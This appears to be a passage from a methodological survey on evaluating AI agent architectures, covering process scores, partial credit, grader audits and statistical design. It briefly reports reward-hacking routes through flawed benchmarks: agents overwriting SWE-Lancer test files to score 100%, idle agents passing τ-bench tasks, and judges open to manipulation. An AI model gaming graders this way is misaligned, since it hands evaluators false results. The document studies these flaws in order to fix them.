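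They propose giving each task a *compliance checklist*. In one example, the agent has to find the Formula One race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen made a well-known remark, then add up the points scored there by drivers over 28. The checklist has 12 questions, including whether the agent searched for the season's calendar, whether it identified the right race, and whether it used a code interpreter for the sum. An LLM judge reads the full trace and answers yes or no to each question. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and the evaluator can choose to give the important steps more weight.

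GPT-4.1 gave the right total but added the numbers without the code interpreter, and scored 84 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure more closely and scored 97, but it picked the wrong drivers and gave a wrong answer. Gritta and colleagues regard the two scores as complementary, and for some uses they are. If a hospital requires dose calculations to go through a checked program, skipping it is a violation even when the answer is right. For a motor racing quiz question, the code interpreter is just one way to add. Gritta and colleagues acknowledge that writing precise questions while leaving room for different routes is "a tricky balancing act".

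Checklists take work to write, so Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, developed a method called TRACE that needs neither a checklist nor a reference path. It stores every tool call, its input and its result in an *evidence bank*, and an LLM judge uses the bank to score three qualities:

- *Efficiency* is the share of the stored evidence that the judge considers necessary for the final answer, |E_min| / |E|. If an agent made five calls and needed four, it scores 0.8.
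- *Hallucination* is the share of steps whose written thought doesn't follow from the evidence collected so far.
- *Adaptivity* is how often the agent responds well to a broken tool. Its next thought must acknowledge the failure, and its next action must be a sensible alternative.

The evidence bank made judges more accurate. Kim and colleagues tested them on runs to which they had added needless steps. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed efficiency correctly 94.6% of the time with the bank and 86.1% of the time with the whole trace and no bank. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 70.5%.

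TRACE can also distinguish between agents with similar outcomes. Qwen-72B and o3-mini both had an overall accuracy of about 52%, but Qwen-72B adapted to 80% of tool failures and o3-mini to 63%. A developer could use that difference to decide what to fix.

TRACE, though, has the same weaknesses as other scores based on reasoning text when it is used to rank architectures. Its hallucination and adaptivity scores depend on written thoughts, which a code-writing agent may not produce. The judge also counts correct knowledge as hallucination if it isn't in the evidence bank. The efficiency score doesn't need thoughts, but it misses wasted searches inside a program if the bank stores the whole program as one call. An agent that does very little can also score well. Mistral-7B had an almost perfect hallucination score but an overall accuracy of 1.5%, because it stopped as soon as it decided it could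 not continue.

Luck is harder to detect than a broken rule, so *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the quality of every turn as well as the result, and passes a run only if both scores are high enough. One agent spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the correct answer. Its task score was perfect, but the run failed because its process score was only 0.38. The paper reports that the process-score threshold filtered out 21.2% of runs as "lucky passes".

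Process scores also helped with training. Wu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen at random or for their process scores. The largest model's average task score was 0.55 with the random runs and 0.64 with the selected ones. This is good evidence that the process score identifies useful training examples, but weaker evidence that a successful run with a low process score was lucky, because a slow search can still be sound.

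### Rules about events that every agent produces

An evaluator can address most of these concerns by checking *events at the interface*: messages to and from the user, requests that reach the tools, the tools' results, and changes to the environment. Any agent that does the job produces these events, whatever its architecture. If a grader uses only the events and the final state, two agents that do the same things in the same order get the same score, however much reasoning either writes.

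For the airline task, the evaluator could set these rules:

| Rule | Evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer agrees to a change before the agent makes it | Messages and the airline's log | A program, with an LLM judge to recognise agreement |
| The agent never changes another reservation, even temporarily | The airline's log | A program |
| Every fare in a message matches an earlier tool result or follows from one by arithmetic | Messages and tool results | Mostly a program |
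| If the agent reports an action, it has completed that action | Messages and the airline's log | An LLM judge to find the claim, a program to check it |
| Statements about policy are true | Messages and the written policy | An LLM judge |

The first rule requires that, for every change of booking b to flight f at time t, the customer agreed to that change at some time u < t. The rule doesn't refer to thoughts, plans or a particular sequence of lookups.

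The rule still affects some architectures more than others. A single program that reads the booking, finds the cheapest flight and makes the change would break the rule, because the customer hasn't yet seen the flight. The code-writing agent would need to run one program to find the flight, ask the customer, and then run a second program to make the change. This takes an extra turn but protects the customer. In a team, the lead agent can ask for permission and a subagent can make the change, as long as the logs show that permission came first.

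Many process checks can become rules of this kind. The evaluator can check that the total equals the sum of the points in the retrieved results, rather than whether the agent used a code interpreter. When a tool is broken, the evaluator can check whether the agent finished the job another way or told the user that it could not, rather than whether the agent acknowledged the failure in a thought. If the method matters, as in the hospital example, the evaluator can require it and tell every agent in advance.

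An evaluator can also guard against luck by requiring that the fares for both dates reach the agent before it changes the booking, whether through two searches, one bulk query or a call from inside a program. The evaluator can also repeat the task with different fares. An agent that guesses among five flights would get three such versions right only 0.8% of the time.

Event rules can't detect bad reasoning when the agent still retrieves the right data, makes the right change and tells the truth. Cao and colleagues concede that their checks have this limit. Developers can still look for such flaws in the reasoning text, but a ranking seems fairer if it scores them only when they affect what the agent does.

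### Partial credit for unfinished work

A pass-or-fail score gives nothing to an agent that does most of a job. This is a problem on hard benchmarks, where nearly every agent may fail. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a *progress rate* for such cases. They divide a task into K subgoals and measure the largest share that the agent has reached so far:

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ f(s_i, g_k).

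Here s_i is the state after step i, and f is 1 if that state matches subgoal g_k and 0 otherwise. For the task "put a clean egg in the microwave", the subgoals are to open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it in the sink, and put it in the microwave. An agent that stops after taking out the egg scores 0.5.

Progress rates can show differences that are hard to see in success rates. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of AgentBoard's tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Four of the researchers also rated 60 runs on each of eight kinds of task, and their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the automatic scores for every kind.

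Agents can still rank differently by progress than by success. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" action on tool-use tasks. A developer might fix that easily, but until then a buyer who needed finished work would prefer the smaller model.

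ToolSandbox gives partial credit in a more flexible way. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The authors define four *milestones*:

1. The settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent has called search_contacts with the right arguments.
3. The agent has called send_message with the right arguments.
4. The message database contains the right text, addressed to the right number.

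The first two milestones can happen in either order, but both must come before the third, and the third before the fourth. The grader compares every turn with every milestone, rates their similarity from 0 to 1, and matches turns to milestones to get the highest average similarity that the required order allows. Extra steps and failed attempts don't lower the score.

*Minefields* are events that must not happen. In one impossible task, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so any call to the function that calculates time differences must use an invented value. The final score is

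score = milestone score × (1 if the agent hit no minefield, otherwise 0).

This is the same idea as the gate in the corrupt-success study. A minefield can apply to every architecture if it describes an event that is harmful or unjustified whatever route the agent takes.

### How a milestone becomes a prescribed route

The text-message task also shows how easily partial credit can reintroduce a reference path. Milestones 1 and 4 describe the state of the phone, but milestone 2 requires a specific tool. An agent that found the recipient's number in an earlier conversation and sent the message correctly would miss milestone 2 and, if it got no credit there, score 0.75 despite completing the task. The evaluator could fix this by requiring only that the agent obtain the right number before sending, or by dropping the milestone, since the message could hardly reach the right person without that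 number.

To avoid some of these conflicts, Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of AgentBoard's tasks so that each edited task had only one possible sequence of subgoals. Agents could still take detours between subgoals, but the edits removed some of the freedom that a comparison of architectures might need to test. On database questions, AgentBoard accepts a correct answer only if the agent followed the expected route. This stops agents from answering from memory, but it may also reject an agent that found the same facts with a different query. As with BFCL, using invented data would remove the need to prescribe a query.

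A milestone can mislead even if it describes only the state. In one Blocksworld task, C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. One agent puts C on the table and then A on B, which satisfies half the goal. Another puts C on the table and picks up B, which satisfies none of it. The first agent needs at least six more actions because it has to take A off again, while the second needs only three. If progress means the share of goal conditions that hold, the agent further from finishing gets the higher score.

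LLM judges make milestones easier to write. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) replaces fixed tests with *grading notes*, statements of what should happen that a judge checks against the run. Because the notes can cover tool calls as well as states and replies, they can still prescribe a route. One of the paper's measures, MaxProgressRate@k, keeps only the best of k runs for each task. An agent with progress of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 over three runs would score 1, and an agent that reached 0.8 every time would score 0.8, although the second made much more progress on average.

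Before using a milestone to compare architectures, an evaluator can check whether a good run could skip it. On the airline task, "the fares for both dates have reached the agent" passes this test, but "the agent calls the flight-search tool twice" fails because one bulk query could return the same fares. Lu and colleagues report that writing milestones took detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions, so it is worth testing each milestone on successful runs from several architectures. If partial credit and completed tasks rank the agents differently, the evaluator should report both rankings and use completed tasks to decide which agent does the job better.

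## Testing the grader before trusting it

A grader can return the wrong verdict whether it compares databases, runs tests or asks a language model. It can reject a real success (a *false negative*) or accept a real failure (a *false positive*). These errors can favour one architecture if the grader recognises that architecture's successes more reliably than another's. Evaluators can find many of these errors early by running the grader on attempts whose correct verdict they already know. People then need to check the grader's verdicts on a sample of real runs, because agents do things that nobody thought to test.

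### Trying known successes and failures

For the airline task, in which the agent moves reservation R17 to flight 214 and tells the customer about the $38 difference, the test attempts might be:

| Attempt | Correct verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The author's reference solution | Pass | The task is impossible, or the expected result is wrong |
| No tool calls and an empty reply | Fail | The grader rewards doing nothing |
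| No tool calls and the reply "Done, it costs $38 more" | Fail | The grader believes what the agent reports |
| R17 moved to flight 305 | Fail | The grader misses small mistakes |
| R17 moved correctly, but R18 cancelled | Fail | The grader ignores side effects |
| R17 moved correctly by a program, with the reply "You'll pay thirty-eight dollars extra" | Pass | The grader is too strict about form |

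Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) automated much of this procedure in *Veritas*, a harness that uses a language model to write graders for new tasks. To measure how good those graders were, they needed official verdicts they could trust, so they tested the official graders first. If a benchmark stores its reference solution as a list of actions, a script produces *near-misses* by removing one action or changing one argument to a neighbouring value, and correct variants by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup. If the reference solution is a program, the script cuts it short or damages one of its output files.

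The team then applies up to five checks:

1. The grader accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some attempts and rejects others.
3. Deleting any one of the grader's checks changes the verdict on at least one attempt. Otherwise, the attempts don't test that check.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the grader or the attempt is at fault.
5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

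The human check is necessary because a damaged solution can still be correct. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 shortened or damaged solutions. Ten of those were grader errors, but the other 34 still met every requirement, sometimes because the script had removed only a line that printed a message.

Zhang and colleagues tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. For 89 tasks, the grader judged every attempt correctly. For another 33, it rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near-miss and caught only 53% of near-misses on average. The remaining 24 are all airline tasks whose reference solution doesn't change the database, so comparing databases can't distinguish that solution from doing nothing. On 23 of these, an agent that did nothing received full marks.

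None of the 146 graders rejected a correct variant, which is encouraging, but the variants were only reference solutions with harmless additions. An evaluator comparing architectures should also test the grader on a successful run from each kind of agent, with the success confirmed by hand.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

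Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such flaws. It rests on two conditions:

- *Task validity*: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is supposed to test.
- *Outcome validity*: the grader reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task.

The idle agent passes without any knowledge of ticket rules, which violates task validity. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, also violated task validity. It left its test files where agents could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, violated outcome validity. Its tests varied the input's values but not its shape or memory layout, so they overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

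Flaws can also lower scores. After OSWorld's release, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which reduced one agent's score there by 28 points.

The checklist has specific questions for each condition. For task validity, developers check that the environment is clean before each run, that agents can't access the answers, and that an automatic solver can complete the task. The questions for outcome validity depend on the grader. A text match should handle negation and should not pass an agent that lists every possible answer. A state comparison should allow every acceptable end state and cover records the agent was not supposed to change. Developers who use an LLM judge need evidence that it is accurate, and the judge must resist manipulation. In the third part of the checklist, developers report the flaws they could not fix and estimate their effect.

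Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Berkeley researchers obtained near-perfect scores on major benchmarks without solving the tasks.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and gets information from the delay. The grader counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never executed it. This mistake inflated scores by 32.5 points.

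For the forbidden airline requests, the evaluator could require the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't allowed. Pairing each forbidden request with a similar permitted one would also work, as with BFCL's incomplete requests.

### Errors that survive expert review

Careful development reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed each of the following errors by running an attempt through the official grader:

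| Benchmark | Grader | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | A program for each task | 27 of 82 tasks accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE | Hand-written tests | 36 of 106 tasks give full marks to a reference fix with one block of changes missing |
| MCP-Atlas | One LLM judge | On 72 of 500 tasks, the verdict changes when the judge sees the same input again; on 47, it rejects a correct paraphrase |
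| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests on the final files | 6 of the 33 tasks that the team could test accept defective output |

Most of the errors made the graders too lenient. One grader in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals from a set of transactions but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. An agent can assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and still get full marks.

Graders written by language models tended to make the opposite mistake: they rejected correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's own graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In one τ²-bench task, a customer was entitled to one free bag, but the coding agent writing the grader had not seen the airline's policy. It looked through existing reservations, found no bags on any basic-economy booking, and concluded that the allowance was zero, so its grader rejected a correct booking. An evaluator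 who uses a model to write graders should test those graders on many correct solutions, including unusual ones.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts may be harder to judge than the ones their scripts produce, so the evaluator also needs to look at agents' real attempts.

### Reading real failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately judged every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs, including all 74 where the models disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure.

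The grader was wrong in 15.3% of its failure verdicts (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had succeeded in 16 of those runs, and the task was broken in the other seven.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Successes marked as failures | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
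| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader rejected the answer. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena checks specific records in a business database, which may explain why no grading errors were found in its 24 runs, but with so few runs its true error rate could still be above 10%.

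The reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, each model or group considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. Those runs included all the difficult cases, so reviewers would probably agree more on ordinary runs, but the 15.3% figure still depends on judgment.

A larger review of a single benchmark found a similar rate. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 website tasks in four setups and had people review every run the grader marked as a failure. Of these 468 runs, 47 (10%) had actually succeeded. The grader had rejected answers for their format, missed some successful changes to the websites, and failed agents that found the right result but ended the run incorrectly.

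Other audits have found similar problems in coding and science:

- OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), published in February, examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark.
- OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.
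- For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, the experts who wrote the tasks explained why GPT-6 Astra had failed each one, and a second group checked their explanations. They found that nine of 168 runs had failed only because of the grader.

All of these audits looked mainly for good work that the grader had rejected, so correcting the verdicts could only raise scores. To get a balanced estimate, auditors also have to read some of the runs that passed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that weak tests in SWE-bench Verified had passed incorrect fixes, leaving 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Reading runs that passed can also reveal corrupt successes like those in the previous section.

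### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% in a few days, although the model had not changed. The benchmark gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard describes two steps in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

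1. Replacing the leaderboard's standard harness with Claude Code, a less constrained harness from the model's maker, raised the score from 42% to 78%.
2. Correcting the grading raised it from 78% to 95%. The team reversed the verdicts on eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

Some grading errors came from how the team set the range of acceptable answers. They ran each paper's code three times and calculated a range from the variation between the results. If all three results were identical, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. In Anthropic's example, a grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and the grader accepted only answers that fit one reading.

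The harness therefore accounted for 36 of the 53 points and the grading for 17. The new harness didn't help every model, since Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in the old one. The grading corrections came from checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand, so comparing its 95% with the old harness's best score of 51% would be unfair unless someone had checked the other agent's failures just as carefully.

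The team had not noticed these errors earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the team built the benchmark. Weak agents rarely got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject. Opus 4.5 often got that far, and it sometimes used a valid method that the team had not expected. A grader that works well for today's agents may therefore be too strict for a better agent or a new architecture, so evaluators need to repeat the audit when either arrives.

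Opus 4.5's failure on the τ²-bench flight task is harder to classify, because it used a loophole in the airline's policy to benefit the customer. The customer would probably call that a success, but the airline might not. The evaluator has to decide whose interests the task represents, then either close the loophole or accept the new outcome, and apply that decision to every agent.

Graders can penalise agents for following instructions. Anthropic reports that in some tasks METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, told agents to reach a certain score but passed only those that exceeded it. Models that stopped at the stated target did worse than models that ignored it.

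### How grading errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share p of its runs. The grader accepts a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures. The observed success rate is then

observed = s·p + f·(1 − p).

If s and f are the same for two agents, the observed gap between them is (s − f) times the true gap. The ranking stays the same as long as s is larger than f, although the gap shrinks. But s can differ between architectures, for example because a code-writing agent reports its results in a format that the grader doesn't always recognise. With f = 0.02 for both agents:

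| | True success, p | Successes accepted, s | Calculation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 | 57.8% |
| Agent B | 66% | 80% | 0.80 × 0.66 + 0.02 × 0.34 | 53.5% |

B is six points better, but the grader scores it more than four points lower. The grader would have to accept about 87% of B's successes to rank it first.

An audit could reveal this error. About 7% of A's recorded failures are really successes, compared with 28% of B's, so a person who read 50 failures from each agent would expect to find about four from A and 14 from B. If q is the observed success rate, a the share of audited passes that were wrong, and b the share of audited failures that were wrong, then

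estimated true success = (1 − a)·q + b·(1 − q).

For B, this gives 0.987 × 0.535 + 0.284 × 0.465, or 66%. With only 50 failures, the estimate of b would be rough, but a difference this large would justify repairing the grader. Combining both agents' failures in one sample would hide the difference.

The WebArena-Lite review shows that s can vary even for a single model. Gan and colleagues changed only the step limit and whether the agent received a written guide to the websites:

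| Setup | Successes according to the grader | Successes after review | Share accepted, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 58 | 84% |
| 15 steps, guide | 49 | 61 | 80% |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 57 | 75% |
| 25 steps, guide | 51 | 63 | 81% |

The last column assumes that all the grader's passes were correct, since nobody reviewed them. Without the guide, the 15-step agent appeared to beat the 25-step agent by six tasks, but after the review it led by only one. Each setup ran once per task, so chance may explain part of the variation in s.

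*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a clearer case from a public leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent trailed a harness built for an airline benchmark by 13 points on tasks involving the database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the grader scored only about half of its runs, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed. A reader of the original leaderboard could easily have concluded that specialised agents were better at the job. Reporting the share of each agent's runs that the grader scored would have exposed the problem.

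### What happens when developers fix a benchmark

Developers have made large repairs to several benchmarks. Sierra, where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released a revised version called τ³-Bench in March 2026. Sierra says the changes correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and make the grading match the policy more closely. Many of the fixes came from an audit by Amazon, and users contributed others, including several from Anthropic. There are more than 75 fixes in total, according to the project's page, *tau2 bench*.

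The Holistic Agent Leaderboard took a more drastic approach, keeping only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in its *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of the discarded tasks had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy prohibited it.

Even so, some flaws seem to have outlasted Sierra's revision. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that did nothing still received full marks on 23 airline tasks. These were probably the revised versions, because the tests also included banking tasks, which first appeared in τ³-Bench.

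Repairing a benchmark's tasks doesn't always change the ranking much. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (*Benchmarks as Software*). According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine tasks relied on software that had changed, and eight didn't provide enough computing resources for at least one valid approach. In others the instructions and tests disagreed, including one that asked for a query in one database language and tested for another.

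Fixing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the fixes had a correlation of 0.958. This is good evidence that a flawed benchmark can still put agents in roughly the right order. However, the correlation would be the same if twelve of the agents had each moved two places, and changes of that size would matter to a buyer.

Changing the grader can have a similar effect. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a judge from a different model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents in the same order. An evaluator should therefore never compare one agent's score from the old grader with another's from the new one. A new grader is most likely to change the ranking when the agents' scores are close or when one agent produces results in an unusual form, as new architectures often do.

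### Using traces in an audit without scoring them

Auditing a grader usually involves reading traces. This is compatible with the earlier sections' advice against scoring them, which was meant to prevent agents from gaining points by explaining themselves well. An auditor reads the trace to find out what happened and still bases the verdict on the outcome. Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced while regularly reading transcripts to see whether its failures were fair.

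Gan and colleagues wrote rules to keep these purposes separate. Their reviewers looked first at the state of the website, then at screenshots, the results of the agent's actions and its final answer. They used the agent's notes only to find other evidence. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but never ran the report. The agent claimed substantial progress in its notes, but the reviewers left the run marked as a failure.

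A careless audit can still favour agents that leave fuller records, because a reviewer can overturn a wrong verdict only if the record contains the evidence. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their runs, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. If one agent's record includes screenshots and another's doesn't, reviewers will probably find more of the first agent's successes that were wrongly marked as failures.

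An evaluator can record the same evidence from the environment for every agent, such as database logs, screenshots and the final files. Reviewers can then read the same number of passes and the same number of failures from each agent, and reach a verdict on each run before learning which agent produced it or seeing its reasoning text. If they find a fault in the grader, the evaluator should fix it and regrade every agent's saved runs, not just the ones the reviewers read.

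Regrading can introduce new errors. Liu found that one faulty check misread four files during regrading and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message. Liu also found saved traces that recorded the grader's actions as the agent's, which could lead a reviewer to blame the agent for what the grader did. Evaluators can guard against both problems by recording whether the agent or the grader took each action, keeping a fixed version of the grader for each set of results, and publishing the verdicts that changed.

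## Running the comparison and reading the numbers

Even with a sound grader, an agent's score varies between runs, and a gap between two architectures may disappear when both use a different model. The evaluator has to decide which agents to run, and how many times, before a difference in scores can mean much.

### Crossing every architecture with every model

In a *crossed design*, every architecture runs with every model on the same tasks. Four architectures, four models, 50 tasks and four runs of each task make 3,200 runs. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, used this design on 107 medical tasks, with five models, five harnesses and three repetitions. They split each average score into

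y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε.

Here μ is the overall mean, α_m is how far model m lies above or below it, and β_h is the same for harness h. The interaction, γ_mh, is the part of a pair's average that these three terms don't predict, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

The invented example from the first section, with two models and two architectures, shows how this works:

| | ReAct loop | Plan first | Average |
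|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Model B | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Average | 55% | 57.5% | 56.25% |

Model A and the ReAct loop each average 1.25 points below the overall mean, so adding the two effects to the mean gives an expected score of 53.75% for model A in the loop. It actually scores 60%, an interaction of 6.25 points. Squaring each effect and summing over the four cells gives 6.25 for the models, 6.25 for the architectures and 156.25 for the interaction, which is 93% of the total. Planning first wins by 2.5 points on average, but it wins by 15 points with model B and loses by 10 with model A, so an evaluator who tested only model A would have reported that the loop was better.

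Each pairing of model and harness needs at least two runs, because one run isn't enough to tell an interaction between the two from ordinary run-to-run variation. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares 66 such pairings, counts one run per task and lists this among its limitations.

In the medical study, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no harness was best in every case. The harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on the questions they all answered. Evaluators should therefore report missing answers separately, because a better stopping rule might fix them without changing the architecture.

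To find out which parts of a harness affect performance, Wang and colleagues built a simple one in which they could switch off one feature at a time: summaries of older history, an explicit plan, or direct access to the list of tools. Replacing direct access with a search function is meant to save context, but it sometimes increased token use or reduced accuracy.

### How much the harness matters

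Published estimates of the harness's importance differ widely. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks. On its score scale, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart, while the best and worst harnesses were only 0.087 apart. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, found a larger effect from the harness than from the model. Changing the harness around one model added 11.0 points, while switching models added 5.1 to 6.0 in the cases tested.

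Both can be right, because the answer depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. In a small experiment, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* found that changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5.0 points, which made the harness look important. The same harnesses would look unimportant if tested with eight models of very different strength. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow with the number of things compared, so using eight models, as the Harbor study did, favours finding a large model effect.

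In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used a more useful yardstick, which is how much a score changes when the same agent runs again. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the agent unchanged. No harness led consistently. On 445 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

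Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't continue replies that hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. The three harnesses differ mainly in their tools, prompts and handling of history, so the study is weaker evidence about planners or teams of agents.

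### When more models help more than more tasks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how well a ranking of models would hold up with other harnesses and tasks. Exchanging the roles of models and architectures in their formula gives the reliability of a ranking of architectures:

reliability = V_A / (V_A + V_AM/m + V_AT/t + V_E/(mt)),

where m is the number of models and t the number of tasks. V_A is the variance between architectures, V_AM and V_AT are the variances of their interactions with models and with tasks, and V_E is everything else. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking contains no error.

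Adding tasks shrinks only the last two terms. If V_A and V_AM are equal, a test on one model can't have a reliability above 0.5, however many tasks it includes. Testing on four models raises that limit to 0.8.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar ceiling in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where most benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. Rankings of complete systems were very reliable (0.935 to 0.994, depending on the benchmark), but the reliability of rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. An evaluator who wants a general conclusion about architectures should therefore consider paying for another model before paying for more tasks.

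### Success in at least one run or in every run

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with two measures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in half their runs. A steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks. An erratic agent has an even chance on every task, every time. Over four runs they look very different:

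| | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic agent | 50% | 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75% | 0.5⁴ = 6.25% |

The erratic agent would suit a programmer who has good tests and can throw away failed attempts. An airline can't rebook a customer four times and keep the best result, so it would probably prefer the steady agent and send the other half of its requests to staff.

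To estimate these measures, the evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least k, and counts the successes, c. For one task,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. If an agent solves a task in six of eight runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Simply raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, which is too high on average because chance variation in c inflates the result.

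Averaging the success rate over tasks before raising it to the kth power is a worse mistake. It would give the steady agent a pass^4 of 6.25% instead of 50%. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. The 42% figure is correct if the agent has a 75% chance on every task, but if it always solves the same three quarters of the tasks, its pass^3 is 75%.

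Some harnesses make several attempts inside a single run and pick one. Comparing that run with one attempt by a simple loop mixes the benefit of the design with the benefit of trying again. A fairer comparison lets the loop spend the same amount of money on retries and choose among its attempts in the same way.

Consistency alone is a poor guide to quality, because an agent that fails the same tasks every time is also consistent. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent with 32.1% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.69, ahead of an agent with 80.8% accuracy and a consistency of 0.65.

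### How far a score can move by chance

If an agent tries n tasks once and succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If an agent succeeds on 50% of 50 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. The 95% interval extends about 14 points on each side, from 36% to 64%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

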